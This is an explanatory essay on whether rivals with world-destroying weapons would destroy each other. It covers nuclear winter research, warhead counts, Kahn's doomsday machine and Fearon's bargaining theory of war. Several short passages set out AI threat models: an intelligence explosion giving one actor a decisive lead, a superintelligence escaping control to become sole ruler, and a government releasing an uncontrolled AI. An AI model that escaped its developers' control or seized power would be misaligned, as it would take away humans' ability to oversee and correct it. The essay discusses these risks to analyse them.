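# Would Powerful Actors with World-Destroying Technology Destroy Each Other?

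## The question and the argument in five steps

World-destroying technology is any weapon or system whose full use would ruin its user's own society as well as the enemy's. Large nuclear arsenals meet or nearly meet this definition, and some writers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to lead to more such technologies, for instance by helping people invent new biological weapons. If a few rivals have such technology and each can destroy the others, will they do so?

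The rivalry could end with one ruler. For example, a government's AI might locate every enemy submarine and missile launcher in the same week, allowing the government to dictate terms a few days later that no one could refuse. The rivalry could also settle into a standing balance, in which everyone stays armed and no one gets far enough ahead to dictate terms. The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War like this, each with enough missiles hidden or dispersed that the other could not count on destroying them all. The rivals could instead agree on shared control, with inspectors from every member country working in every uranium plant and large data centre, and a common council deciding what anyone may build. Or they could destroy each other. Two governments might fire within the same hour, and a year later neither would have a capital, a power grid or enough food. Self-destruction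 here means a war among powerful actors that leaves none of them, including the attacker, able to carry on as before.

The obvious actors are states, but the people who control a state's weapons may be a ruling party, a junta or a president with sole authority to launch. A company could also become such an actor if it built a powerful enough AI, and so could one person in command of AI that obeys orders. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites several writers who think that whoever reached superintelligence first, state or not, could take over the world.

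Technology could shrink this group of actors in two ways. First, an AI that speeds up AI research helps build its successor, which speeds up research further, so a lead of a few months might grow until nobody else could close it. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. Second, AI could replace the people rulers depend on. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to fight and govern, and those people could refuse or delay orders. If obedient machines did their work, far fewer people would have to cooperate for a war to happen.

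But cheap biological weapons would allow small groups to commit mass killings, so the number of people able to cause a catastrophe could rise even while the number able to build the strongest AI falls.

### The basic terms

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that the notion is relative, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage depends on what rivals have, so a hundred atomic bombs would give an actor near-total command over a world that had none, but very little over a rival with a hundred of its own in places nobody can find.

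An actor that fully used such a lead would create a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) says this decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop would all qualify, so a singleton can exist under more than one of the four outcomes. Rule by one actor always counts, but shared control counts only if the common authority can overrule every member. A treaty that governments may leave at six months' notice does not meet that condition.

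Bostrom also thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last for ever. If he is right, the four outcomes differ in how easily the world could leave them. A balance can collapse at any time and members can quit a treaty, but nobody can undo a general war, and perhaps nobody could unseat a well-equipped world ruler. Given enough time, the world is therefore more likely to end up with one of the last two.

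A first strike is an attack that aims to disarm a rival before it can use its weapons. A state that attacks first by bombing a city, but leaves the enemy's missiles alone, has not carried out a first strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. When both sides have it, there is mutual assured destruction, meaning each can destroy the other even after being attacked.

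A technology is offence-dominant when attacking takes far fewer resources than defending or is much more likely to succeed. Whether an offence-dominant weapon rewards the side that fires first depends on the target. Nuclear missiles can easily destroy cities, but so far they are much less effective against submarines whose location is unknown. A government that cannot protect its cities may therefore still have nothing to gain by firing first, because its enemy's submarines could survive and retaliate.

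Preemptive and preventive attacks are harder to tell apart. A state attacks preemptively when it thinks the enemy is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the enemy to become too strong later. Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmark, both have nuclear missiles. If Arden fires because its satellites show Belmark fuelling its missiles and moving ministers into bunkers, the attack is preemptive. If Belmark's missiles are idle but its engineers are three years away from a shield that would stop anything Arden could launch, and Arden fires while its missiles can still get through, the attack is preventive.

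The two stories differ in what would have held Arden back. In the first, proof that the fuelling was a drill would have been enough. In the second, no report about Belmark's present intentions would help, because Arden may already accept that Belmark is peaceful today. Arden would need a promise it could trust about how Belmark will behave once its shield is up. Strategists call this a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later.

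"Preventive" and "preemptive" are easily confused. *Great Power Conflict* (Stein-Perlman, 2021), a list of war scenarios that its author no longer endorses, describes a state attacking because a rival will soon become much more powerful. The scenario is headed "Preventive attack", but in the text the state attacks "preemptively". By the Arden test, the attack is preventive. AI makes the confusion more likely because a rival in the middle of an intelligence explosion might go from ordinary to unbeatable within weeks, and a preventive attacker would then be in as much of a hurry as a preemptive one. The two attackers would still have different motives, and different assurances might calm them down.

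### From atomic bombs to AI

Wells (1914) raised the question in *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. He reasoned from offence-dominance. As people learned to command more energy, their power to strike a blow had grown, but their ability to escape one had not. He thought the trend would also give small groups more destructive power, until one man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city.

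In the novel's war, which Wells set in the late 1950s, an attack wrecks the French War Control in Paris. The officer in charge of France's atomic bombs hears the news, announces that strategy and reasons of state are over, and leaves for Berlin before dawn. He can retaliate because his aircraft are scattered across the countryside, hidden under hay in barns and woods. This is a second-strike capability, described in 1914, but it does not deter the attack. Perhaps it could not have, because the force was hidden and nobody had yet seen such a bomb in action, so the attackers had little idea what retaliation to expect.

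Fighting then spreads as governments attack in a panic "to use their bombs first". China and Japan destroy Moscow, the United States attacks Japan, and by the spring of 1959 fires burn at nearly two hundred sites. Wells has the surviving rulers meet above Lake Maggiore to set up one government for the world only after this mutual destruction is well advanced.

A novel is evidence that someone had the idea, but not that events would happen that way. Wells himself came to doubt the ending. In a 1921 preface, he still held that science had made separate sovereign states impossible. But the First World War had produced only the League of Nations, which he thought feeble, and he wondered whether the disaster had been too small or too slow to shock people into anything better.

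J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, took up this question when the United States and the Soviet Union were already stockpiling them. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, but he found little comfort in the American lead. He wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset the Soviet two-thousandth. Two thousand bombs can ruin a country, and owning ten times as many does not stop them from arriving. He compared the two powers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other at the risk of its own life.

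In Oppenheimer's image, a scorpion that stings risks death but might live, though people usually remember the image as certain death for both. He expected the two countries to reach this position long before their political quarrel had a reasonable chance of easing. He saw two good ways out, the reform or collapse of the enemy and a regulation of armaments within a general settlement, but he expected neither soon. The Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, had failed long before. That left a balance, and he worried that Americans who learned how precarious it was might accept preventive war too readily. He wanted them told anyway, and he thought it good for peace that the Soviet government should know roughly what it faced.

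People writing about AI today raise the same fears. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AGI: the rival may win, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of what they build. Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle has no equivalent of the third danger. If a superintelligence escaped control, it might become the sole ruler at the end of the rivalry. Bostrom has described a wider class of technologies that would give powerful actors both the means and an incentive to devastate civilisation. Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, has argued that the owners of obedient AI would be under pressure to attack first.

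All this is more speculative than Oppenheimer's article. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, whereas Oppenheimer was writing about bombs that existed. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to disarm a nuclear power.

### Five premises

From these writings one can assemble an argument that the rivalry ends in self-destruction. It has five premises.

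1. A few actors will hold weapons that can ruin all of them.
2. They will find no settlement that all can trust.
3. Each will have reason to strike first.
4. Fear of retaliation will not restrain them for ever.
5. None can win cleanly.

The argument works by elimination. Premise 1 describes the situation. Premise 2 rules out shared control, premises 3 and 4 together rule out a lasting balance, and premise 5 rules out a ruler taking over with his own society intact. That leaves mutual destruction. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should therefore be able to say which premise is false, and their answer will usually indicate which other outcome to expect.

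Premise 1 can fail in two ways. The weapons may spread to thousands of holders, as Wells feared, and then the problem looks more like policing than like rivalry between great powers. Or one actor may get them well before anyone else and use that lead to stop others from getting them.

Premise 2 depends on the word "trust", because rivals can sign a treaty and still worry about whether the other side is keeping it. AI might help with this problem as well as make it worse. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements and might allow countries to make binding commitments, which would weaken the premise considerably.

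Premise 4 says only that restraint will fail at some point, so eighty years without nuclear war do not refute it. Rendall and colleagues think nuclear deterrence is close to certain to fail in the long run. That follows if the yearly chance of failure stays above some fixed level greater than zero, however low. But if the chance keeps shrinking fast enough, the total risk over all future years can stay well below certainty, and the premise then needs a different argument.

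For the argument to work, premise 5 has to rule out bloodless surrender as well as battlefield victory. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might not need to fight, since rivals who see that they will lose may give in.

The most serious difficulty is that premises 3 and 5 are in tension. If nobody can win, a strike that also ruins the attacker looks pointless, and a government that understood its position would wait. The argument therefore holds only if something else would cause a losing strike, and the candidates are fear, error and a false hope of victory.

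Fear could lead a government to launch a strike that cannot win, because striking may still be less bad than being struck. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 million people if the enemy strikes first, 80 million if it strikes first itself, and nobody if neither attacks. Its own strike saves only 20 million because many enemy missiles will survive. Counting only lives, striking has the smaller expected loss when the government puts the chance of an enemy attack above 80 per cent. If striking first reduced the loss to 20 million, the threshold would be 20 per cent. So the truer premise 5 is, the more likely a government must think an attack is before premise 3 holds. A preventive attacker instead fears life under a stronger rival. It must regard that life as nearly as bad as ruin, and some governments might.

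A war can start by error even if no one has a reason to strike. In one of Stein-Perlman's scenarios, automated systems on hair trigger interact faster than people can follow, and a glitch sets off a "counterattack" against a country that has done nothing. This path to war doesn't require premise 3, but it depends on bad luck rather than incentives, and better engineering could reduce the risk.

False hope requires that premise 5 be true and that someone with the power to launch not believe it. AI may make such mistakes easier. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but, as Rendall and colleagues point out, they have no comparable way to measure AI capability. A secret cyberattack may also have crippled one side's forces before a crisis without its knowledge. Both sides could then go to war expecting to do well. Oppenheimer's advice to let the enemy know the basic facts is a sensible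 answer to such mistakes, but it helps less against fear, because two governments can agree exactly on how much each would lose and still dread striking second.

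## What would count as self-destruction, and which weapons could cause it

Premise 1 is that a few actors will hold weapons that can ruin all of them. Nuclear arsenals are the obvious candidates. But people use "ruin" and "destruction" to mean very different amounts of damage, which causes some disagreements about nuclear war.

### Four levels of harm

Suppose Arden and Belmark go to war. If a missile kills Arden's cabinet and little else, Arden loses its ruling group but will probably have a new one within weeks. If both countries lose their large cities, their power grids and most of their industry, the war has ruined them both, though a farmer in a neutral country might notice only higher fuel prices. If trade, government and industry break down in most of the world, including neutral countries, civilisation has collapsed. If nobody survives, or too few people survive to keep the species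 going, humans go extinct.

A larger harm doesn't always include the smaller ones. For example, Arden's rulers, who decide whether to fire, might live in a bunker with ten years of food while the rest of the country starves.

The argument for self-destruction requires that war would ruin the countries fighting it, including the attacker. Losing the ruling group is not enough, because the country can carry on much as before, although a dictator who cares only about his own position may fear that loss as much as anything worse. The argument doesn't require collapse or extinction. Either would make the war a far greater disaster, but a government that expects to lose its own cities already has a strong reason not to start a war. The evidence that war would cause human extinction is also thin. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause it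 directly.

By this standard, large nuclear arsenals would cause self-destruction whenever both sides fire most of their weapons. The outcome is harder to judge if one side disarms the other and takes no fire in return. Blast and heat would then ruin only the victim, and whether the attacker also suffers would depend mostly on smoke from the fires.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is a long period of cold and dim sunlight after a nuclear war. It would begin with fires, because a nuclear explosion over a city ignites buildings across many square kilometres. The separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire whose rising hot air pulls in wind from every side. The smoke contains black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight.

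How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes most of it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, where there is no rain, it can stay for years. Robock and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, calculated that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it even higher, where it clears very slowly. Winds would spread it around the globe, so countries far from the fighting would also lose sunlight. Land would cool quickly and oceans more slowly, and rainfall would change within about two weeks. Crops in cold regions would not get enough warm days to ripen.

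*Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated the effect of 150 million tonnes of soot in two climate models. In both, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by more than 8 °C. During the last ice age, the Earth was about 5 °C colder than now.

The review of extinction risks takes its famine estimates from Xia and colleagues (2022), who fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries. They examined six amounts of soot, the first five from imagined wars between India and Pakistan and the last from an imagined war in which bombs hit the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

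| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed by the explosions | Without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

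The last column rests on strong assumptions about what people would do. Xia and colleagues assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade in food then stops. They also assumed that each country switches half its livestock grain to human use and gives as many people as it can the bare minimum of food, while everyone else gets nothing. The numbers are out of 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries they studied.

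With 47 million tonnes of soot, how people behaved could make the difference between 2.5 billion deaths and none. Xia and colleagues found that there could still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain now meant for animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across borders, though it would be unrealistic to expect this after a nuclear war. The study leaves out emergency foods that need little light, which could save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

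With 150 million tonnes of soot, the world's crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories, so sharing food would not be enough. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia is an exception because it grows a lot of wheat, which does fairly well there in the model, and New Zealand would also be less badly affected. If these results are roughly right, a war on that scale could cause civilisation to collapse in much of the world, but they give little reason to expect extinction.

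### Would the soot rise high enough?

The strongest challenge to these estimates comes from Los Alamos. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from the smallest of the wars above, with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, instead of assuming how much soot they would send up.

When Reisner and colleagues placed 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres up in their model, they got much the same cooling as earlier teams. But their simulated fires made only about 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove it. None of their runs produced a nuclear winter. The effects on global temperature were small, faded within five years and fell mainly on the high Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares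 this work with a 2014 study by Mills and colleagues, who found severe cooling, and attributes the disagreement to the soot and the kind of fire each team put into its models.

Robock and two colleagues objected in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had given the fire too little to burn, as if the bombs had fallen on a suburb, and had used winds too strong for a firestorm. They also said the team had stopped the simulation too early and left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in a smoke cloud, which helps the cloud rise. In the *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and pointed out that its winds, at 2.4 metres per second, were gentle enough for a firestorm. It accepted that the heat from condensation needed more work.

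The argument about fuel seems to matter most. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, modelled the same hundred bombs and found effects lasting about four years, where earlier studies had found eight to fifteen. According to ZME Science, the Livermore team expected the world to cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city centres burned, and hardly at all if the bombs started fires only in suburbs. So the climate effect of this small war depends heavily on how much burnable material each street of the target cities contains, a quantity people can measure.

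In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the historian Andrew Ross suspects that institutions have shaped the science. Ross notes that university scientists have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have mostly disputed it, and that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy. The pattern justifies some suspicion, but the Livermore study doesn't fit it very neatly, and knowing who funded a study doesn't settle how high soot rises.

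At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed research on the environmental effects of nuclear war. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside the committee's task. The committee judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about what happens before and after the climate changes. They cannot reliably predict which targets governments would choose, how modern cities would burn or how societies would respond to failed harvests, and each uncertainty adds to the next.

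The committee also thought that earlier researchers had often assumed implausibly large wars. It expected countries to hold back about half their stockpiles, and it proposed that future studies examine cases with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest of these has fewer than half the warheads of the 150-million-tonne case. The committee also asked for several teams to run the same scenarios so that their results could be compared. Nobody had organised this thoroughly in forty years of dispute. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

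A government would need great confidence in the most optimistic fire models to dismiss the danger of famine from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Whether a war of a hundred small bombs would cause famine is an open question.

### How many warheads there are

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for possible use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that publishes the estimates, thinks 2,100 to 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

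The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen from over 70,000 in the 1980s. It is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, but the number available for use has begun to rise. The usable warheads matter more to the question of self-destruction.

The worst-case famine estimate assumes a war with 4,400 warheads. That is more than all nine nuclear-armed countries have deployed, so governments would have to bring weapons out of storage. The National Academies' largest case involves only 2,000 warheads, but these would still hit a great many cities if the attackers aimed at them.

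No agreement now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, DW reported. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads under its counting rules. Either government can now load more warheads onto its existing missiles without violating a treaty, though the expiry does not itself add any weapons.

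### Ruin without retaliation

Mutual assured destruction requires an enemy who can fire back, but Robock and Toon (2012) argued in *Self-assured destruction* that smoke from burning cities might be enough to make an attack suicidal. If an American attack destroyed every Russian weapon on the ground, the smoke could still ruin the American harvest. The astronomer Carl Sagan had made the same argument in the 1980s. Some researchers use the term "pragmatic limit" for the number of weapons above which a country would damage its own interests by using them. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper about testing leaves as emergency food, mentions that most nuclear powers have passed this limit.

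If Robock and Toon are right, premise 5, that nobody can win cleanly, is much better supported. An attacker could find every enemy submarine and still lose. But self-assured destruction doesn't rule out winning through a bloodless surrender, since no cities would burn.

One weakness of the idea, which people tend to overlook, is that a first strike aimed at weapons might produce well under 150 million tonnes of soot, and at lower amounts the damage is very uneven. Many missile silos stand in open farmland, where there is far less to burn than in a city. An attacker who knew about nuclear winter could also try to avoid urban targets, but could not avoid them all, since ports, airfields and command posts are often in or near cities.

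Xia and colleagues estimate that food losses would vary widely between countries. If each country gave half its livestock grain to people, 16 million tonnes of soot would leave the United States with about as much food as it had in 2010, because Americans grow so much animal feed. Russia would have less than half of its 2010 supply. An American planner who trusted these figures might conclude that his country could survive smoke that would starve Russia. He would be fatally wrong if the war produced 47 million tonnes, because the United States would then lose nearly 80 per cent of its food.

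India and Pakistan are further south and would cool less. With 27 million tonnes of smoke, an amount Xia and colleagues based on a war between the two, both would have somewhat more food than in 2010, ignoring damage from the bombs themselves. China would lose about 60 per cent of its food. The smoke from such a war might therefore harm neutral countries more than India and Pakistan. These results come from one set of models, and nobody should base plans on them, but they suggest that the term "self-assured destruction" fits a huge attack by a northern power much better than it fits nuclear attacks in general.

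### If leaders do not believe it

The smoke from a nuclear war can deter leaders only if they expect it to cause a nuclear winter. If they are wrong to expect one, they may be more cautious than they need to be, which does little harm. But if nuclear winter is real and they dismiss it, they could go to war in the false hope of escaping ruin.

Many officials seem unpersuaded. Robock and Toon complained in a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that military planners treat environmental effects as collateral damage. Ross says that the US Department of Defense has confined its assessments to effects such as blast and local fallout. Ossoff (2016) listed the French and Russian governments among the sceptics who think recent studies add nothing useful or are too inconclusive to guide policy. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the new United Nations study.

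But a leader can take nuclear winter into account without being sure it would happen. Suppose Arden's president is certain that a first strike would destroy all of Belmark's missiles, but her advisers see a one in four chance that it would cause a famine that kills 120 million of her own people. Uncertainty about the soot lowers the expected number of deaths from 120 million to 30 million, which is still enormous. If the advisers leave the climate out of their briefing because the science is unsettled, they are in effect telling her that the chance of famine is zero.

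If only one side believes in nuclear winter, the belief restrains only that side. Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, came close to raising this worry in 2023, when he told the National Academies committee that the United States was open to science in a way other nations were not. Ross replies that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took nuclear winter more seriously than the Reagan administration did. Either way, a government has good reason to want its rival to understand the danger, and joint research would help more than a study that one side can dismiss as propaganda.

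### The doomsday machine

An attacker can hope that the soot will stay low. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a weapon that would leave an attacker no hope of surviving. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the passage. The machine, which would cost perhaps 10 billion dollars, would lie thousands of feet underground and be built only to kill everyone on Earth. Sensors across the United States would send data to a computer. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the machine and nobody could stop it.

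Kahn's machine looks almost perfect as a threat, because an attacker could not destroy it first or hope that a shocked president would decide against revenge. According to a Hudson Institute account of his work, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. The machine does well on the first four criteria and terribly on the last two. Kahn rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people, too automatically. He also objected to putting people in charge of it, since he thought no country would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

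He also saw that if one country used the machine to forbid more acts, its rival would build one too. Suppose Washington announced a list and promised to blow up the world if Moscow did anything on it. Moscow would rush to build its own machine with its own list, and the first rule on each list would probably be that the other side must not have such a machine.

Kahn had worried that some colonel might read about the machine and ask for one, but he found that almost everybody rejected the idea. He thought most leaders would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even make concessions to the point of surrender, than build it. His main reason was that the United States and the Soviet Union both had a great deal and wanted to keep it, and the Soviet Union expected to gain more without running great risks. Another reason is that an ordinary arsenal already deters most attacks, so the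 machine would add very little deterrence while creating a new way for its owners to be killed.

No state is known to have built a doomsday machine. Such a machine deters only rivals who know about it, so the lack of a known example is better evidence that none exists than it would be for most secret weapons. Kahn thought a milder version, which he called the Homicide Pact Machine, was tempting. If deterrence failed, it would automatically bring about the destruction of both countries, each by the other's weapons. He observed that policymakers "prefer being killed by the other side". The Soviet Union later developed a partly automatic retaliation system that was closer to this than to a device that kills everyone.

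Kahn's explanation depends on who has the weapon. A government with cities, trade and a future to protect has good reasons to refuse a doomsday machine. A ruler who expects to die within a month has fewer such reasons, as does a group that wants the world to end.

### Weapons that come back to their user

An engineered pathogen, a germ altered to make it more dangerous, might also kill people on the side that released it. Travellers can carry an infection back to the country it came from, whereas nuclear explosions happen where they are aimed, even if the smoke drifts. That makes a highly contagious pathogen a poor weapon for a state that wants to win a war and govern afterwards. The state might try to protect its own people beforehand, but the preparations could reveal its plans, and the protection might not last if the pathogen changed.

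People who don't care about surviving would have less reason to avoid using pathogens, but those most willing to use them may not be powerful actors. So although pathogens could certainly threaten several powerful states at once, they probably support premise 1 less than their destructive power suggests. A state might still keep one as a last-resort threat against invasion. It would then face some of the problems of Kahn's machine, and the pathogen could also escape during storage or testing.

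An AI that escapes control differs again, because hardly anyone would want that outcome. Its developers would have tried to build an AI that obeys them and failed. The threat of retaliation can deter people deciding whether to attack, but developers who believe their system is safe are not making that decision. A country could threaten war if they continued, but once an AI had escaped, punishing its makers might achieve nothing.

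An escape could ruin every rival without any war between them, which would be a catastrophe but not self-destruction as defined here. It could become part of a war if rivals rushed poorly understood systems into combat, or if a losing government released such a system on purpose. A system released on purpose would resemble a doomsday machine, but the government could not use it to make a precise threat because nobody could know beforehand what it would do.

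## Why rivals might fight a war that both would lose

Premise 2 is that the rivals will find no settlement that all can trust. War harms both sides, so there should usually be a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard study of why governments miss such deals. Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who escape the harm of war, and asks how two governments that understand their own interests could still fight.

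### The deals that beat war

Suppose Arden and Belmark both claim a province worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, Arden wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise Belmark does. Whoever wins, Arden suffers losses of a and Belmark suffers losses of b from the fighting, measured in the same units as the province's value. War is therefore worth p − a to Arden on average, and 1 − p − b to Belmark.

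Let x be Arden's share in a peaceful deal. Arden prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − a. Belmark gets 1 − x, so it prefers the deal if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Both therefore prefer a deal to war if x is between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

If Arden would win a war 60 per cent of the time and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of the province by fighting, both sides would prefer any split that gives Arden between 0.4 and 0.8 to war. If Arden holds only 0.3, it would rather fight than keep what it has. But Belmark can prevent the war by handing over slightly more than 0.1. That would leave Belmark with nearly 0.6, compared with the 0.2 it could expect from fighting.

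Now suppose the two are evenly matched and war would cost each of them 0.9. War is then worth −0.4 to each, and the range of shares that both prefer to war runs from −0.4 to 1.4. Shares can only go from 0 to 1, so both would prefer any possible division to war. Arden and Belmark would each rather give up the whole province than fight for it. It is harder to explain why anyone would start a more ruinous war if they understood how ruinous it would be.

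If every division is better than war for both Arden and Belmark, so is having no agreement at all. Even if they distrusted each other completely, each could keep what it already holds. Premise 2 can therefore be true without leading to war.

These costs are measured relative to the stakes. The same million deaths might count as a cost of 50 in a dispute over fishing rights and 0.9 in a dispute over Arden's survival. So a very destructive war can have a fairly low cost in Fearon's sense if the alternative is terrible enough.

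### Bluffing and stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon finds three logically coherent explanations for war between rational governments: private information combined with a motive to bluff, commitment problems, and stakes that cannot be divided.

Governments know more about their own forces than their rivals do, so both may expect to win. In the example with costs of 0.2, suppose Arden puts its chance of victory at 80 per cent and Belmark puts its own at 70 per cent. War then looks worth 0.6 to Arden and 0.5 to Belmark, and no division of a province worth 1 can give them both that much.

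Rivals who disagree about who would win a war could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to lie or keep quiet. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and had repeatedly offered compromises. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to work.

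This explanation is much weaker when war would ruin both sides. Suppose war would do 0.9 in damage to each side and both are certain of victory. War still looks worth only 0.1 to each, so both would prefer any deal that gives Arden between 0.1 and 0.9. In general, once the damage to the two sides adds up to more than 1, some deal is better for both than war, however much they disagree about who would win. For the explanation to hold, the governments would also have to underestimate the damage they would suffer.

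A government may also misjudge how much its rival will put up with before fighting. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Any Russian government would have given the same warning whether or not it meant to fight.

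Fearon models this with a state that must decide how much to seize without knowing how badly a war would hurt its rival. Seizing more increases both its gain and the risk of war. The more a war would hurt the seizing state, the less risk it should run, so the prospect of ruin ought to make it careful, though the risk need not fall to zero. To show that it will fight, a government has to do something a bluffer would be afraid to do, such as mobilising its army, and that can bring on the war it wants to avoid. Even a small risk of a ruinous war is frightening, so running that risk is a convincing way to show resolve.

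This explanation therefore still holds, but it now describes wars that neither side chose. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If each crisis had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war in fifty crises would be about 40 per cent.

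Indivisible stakes are a weaker explanation for war. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. In the example with a range of 0.4 to 0.8, giving Arden everything and giving it nothing are both outside the range, so an indivisible province would lead to war. But Fearon points out that governments can usually get around indivisibility by paying each other, linking one issue to another or drawing lots, as mafia dons have apparently done to allocate construction contracts.

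Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two governments that regard war as a gamble would both do better with a lottery that had the same odds and destroyed nothing. But each would have to trust the other to accept the result if it lost, and Powell counts this as a commitment problem.

If war does 0.9 in damage to each side, the two sides don't even need a lottery, because both would rather let either one have the whole prize than fight. World rule may be the least divisible stake there is, but indivisibility alone would not make two rivals destroy each other over it. The side that gave up the prize would also have to expect something worse than going without it.

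### When power is about to shift

Commitment problems are harder to dismiss. They can arise from an advantage in striking first, from a coming shift in power, or from a concession that strengthens whoever receives it. Fearon's example of the third is Stalin's demand in 1939 for some tiny Finnish islands, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

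Powell argues that in all three, power shifts quickly and by a large amount, and the side that gains cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

Take Arden again, whose missiles will be useless once Belmark finishes its shield. Suppose the shield will be ready next period, and the two countries are dividing an income worth 1 each period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value income next period at nine tenths of the same income now. The whole stream of income is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

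If Arden attacks now, it has a half chance of taking everything, so war is worth 5 − c, where c is what Arden loses by fighting. If it waits, it will almost never win. Belmark can offer Arden all of this period's income, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of later income, but Arden has no reason to believe the promise, because once the shield is up Belmark could take nearly everything by force while losing little. Peace is therefore worth about 1 to Arden, so it does better by attacking if c is below about 4.

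If c is 3 for both countries, war is worth 2 to each. A permanent deal that gave Arden 30 per cent of the income would be worth 3 to Arden and 7 to Belmark. Both would take that deal if someone could enforce it, but nobody can, so they fight. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

If c is 9, war is worth −4 to Arden, which is worse than even a peace that gives it one good period and then almost nothing. A declining side that expects war to ruin it has no reason to fight if the peace is bearable.

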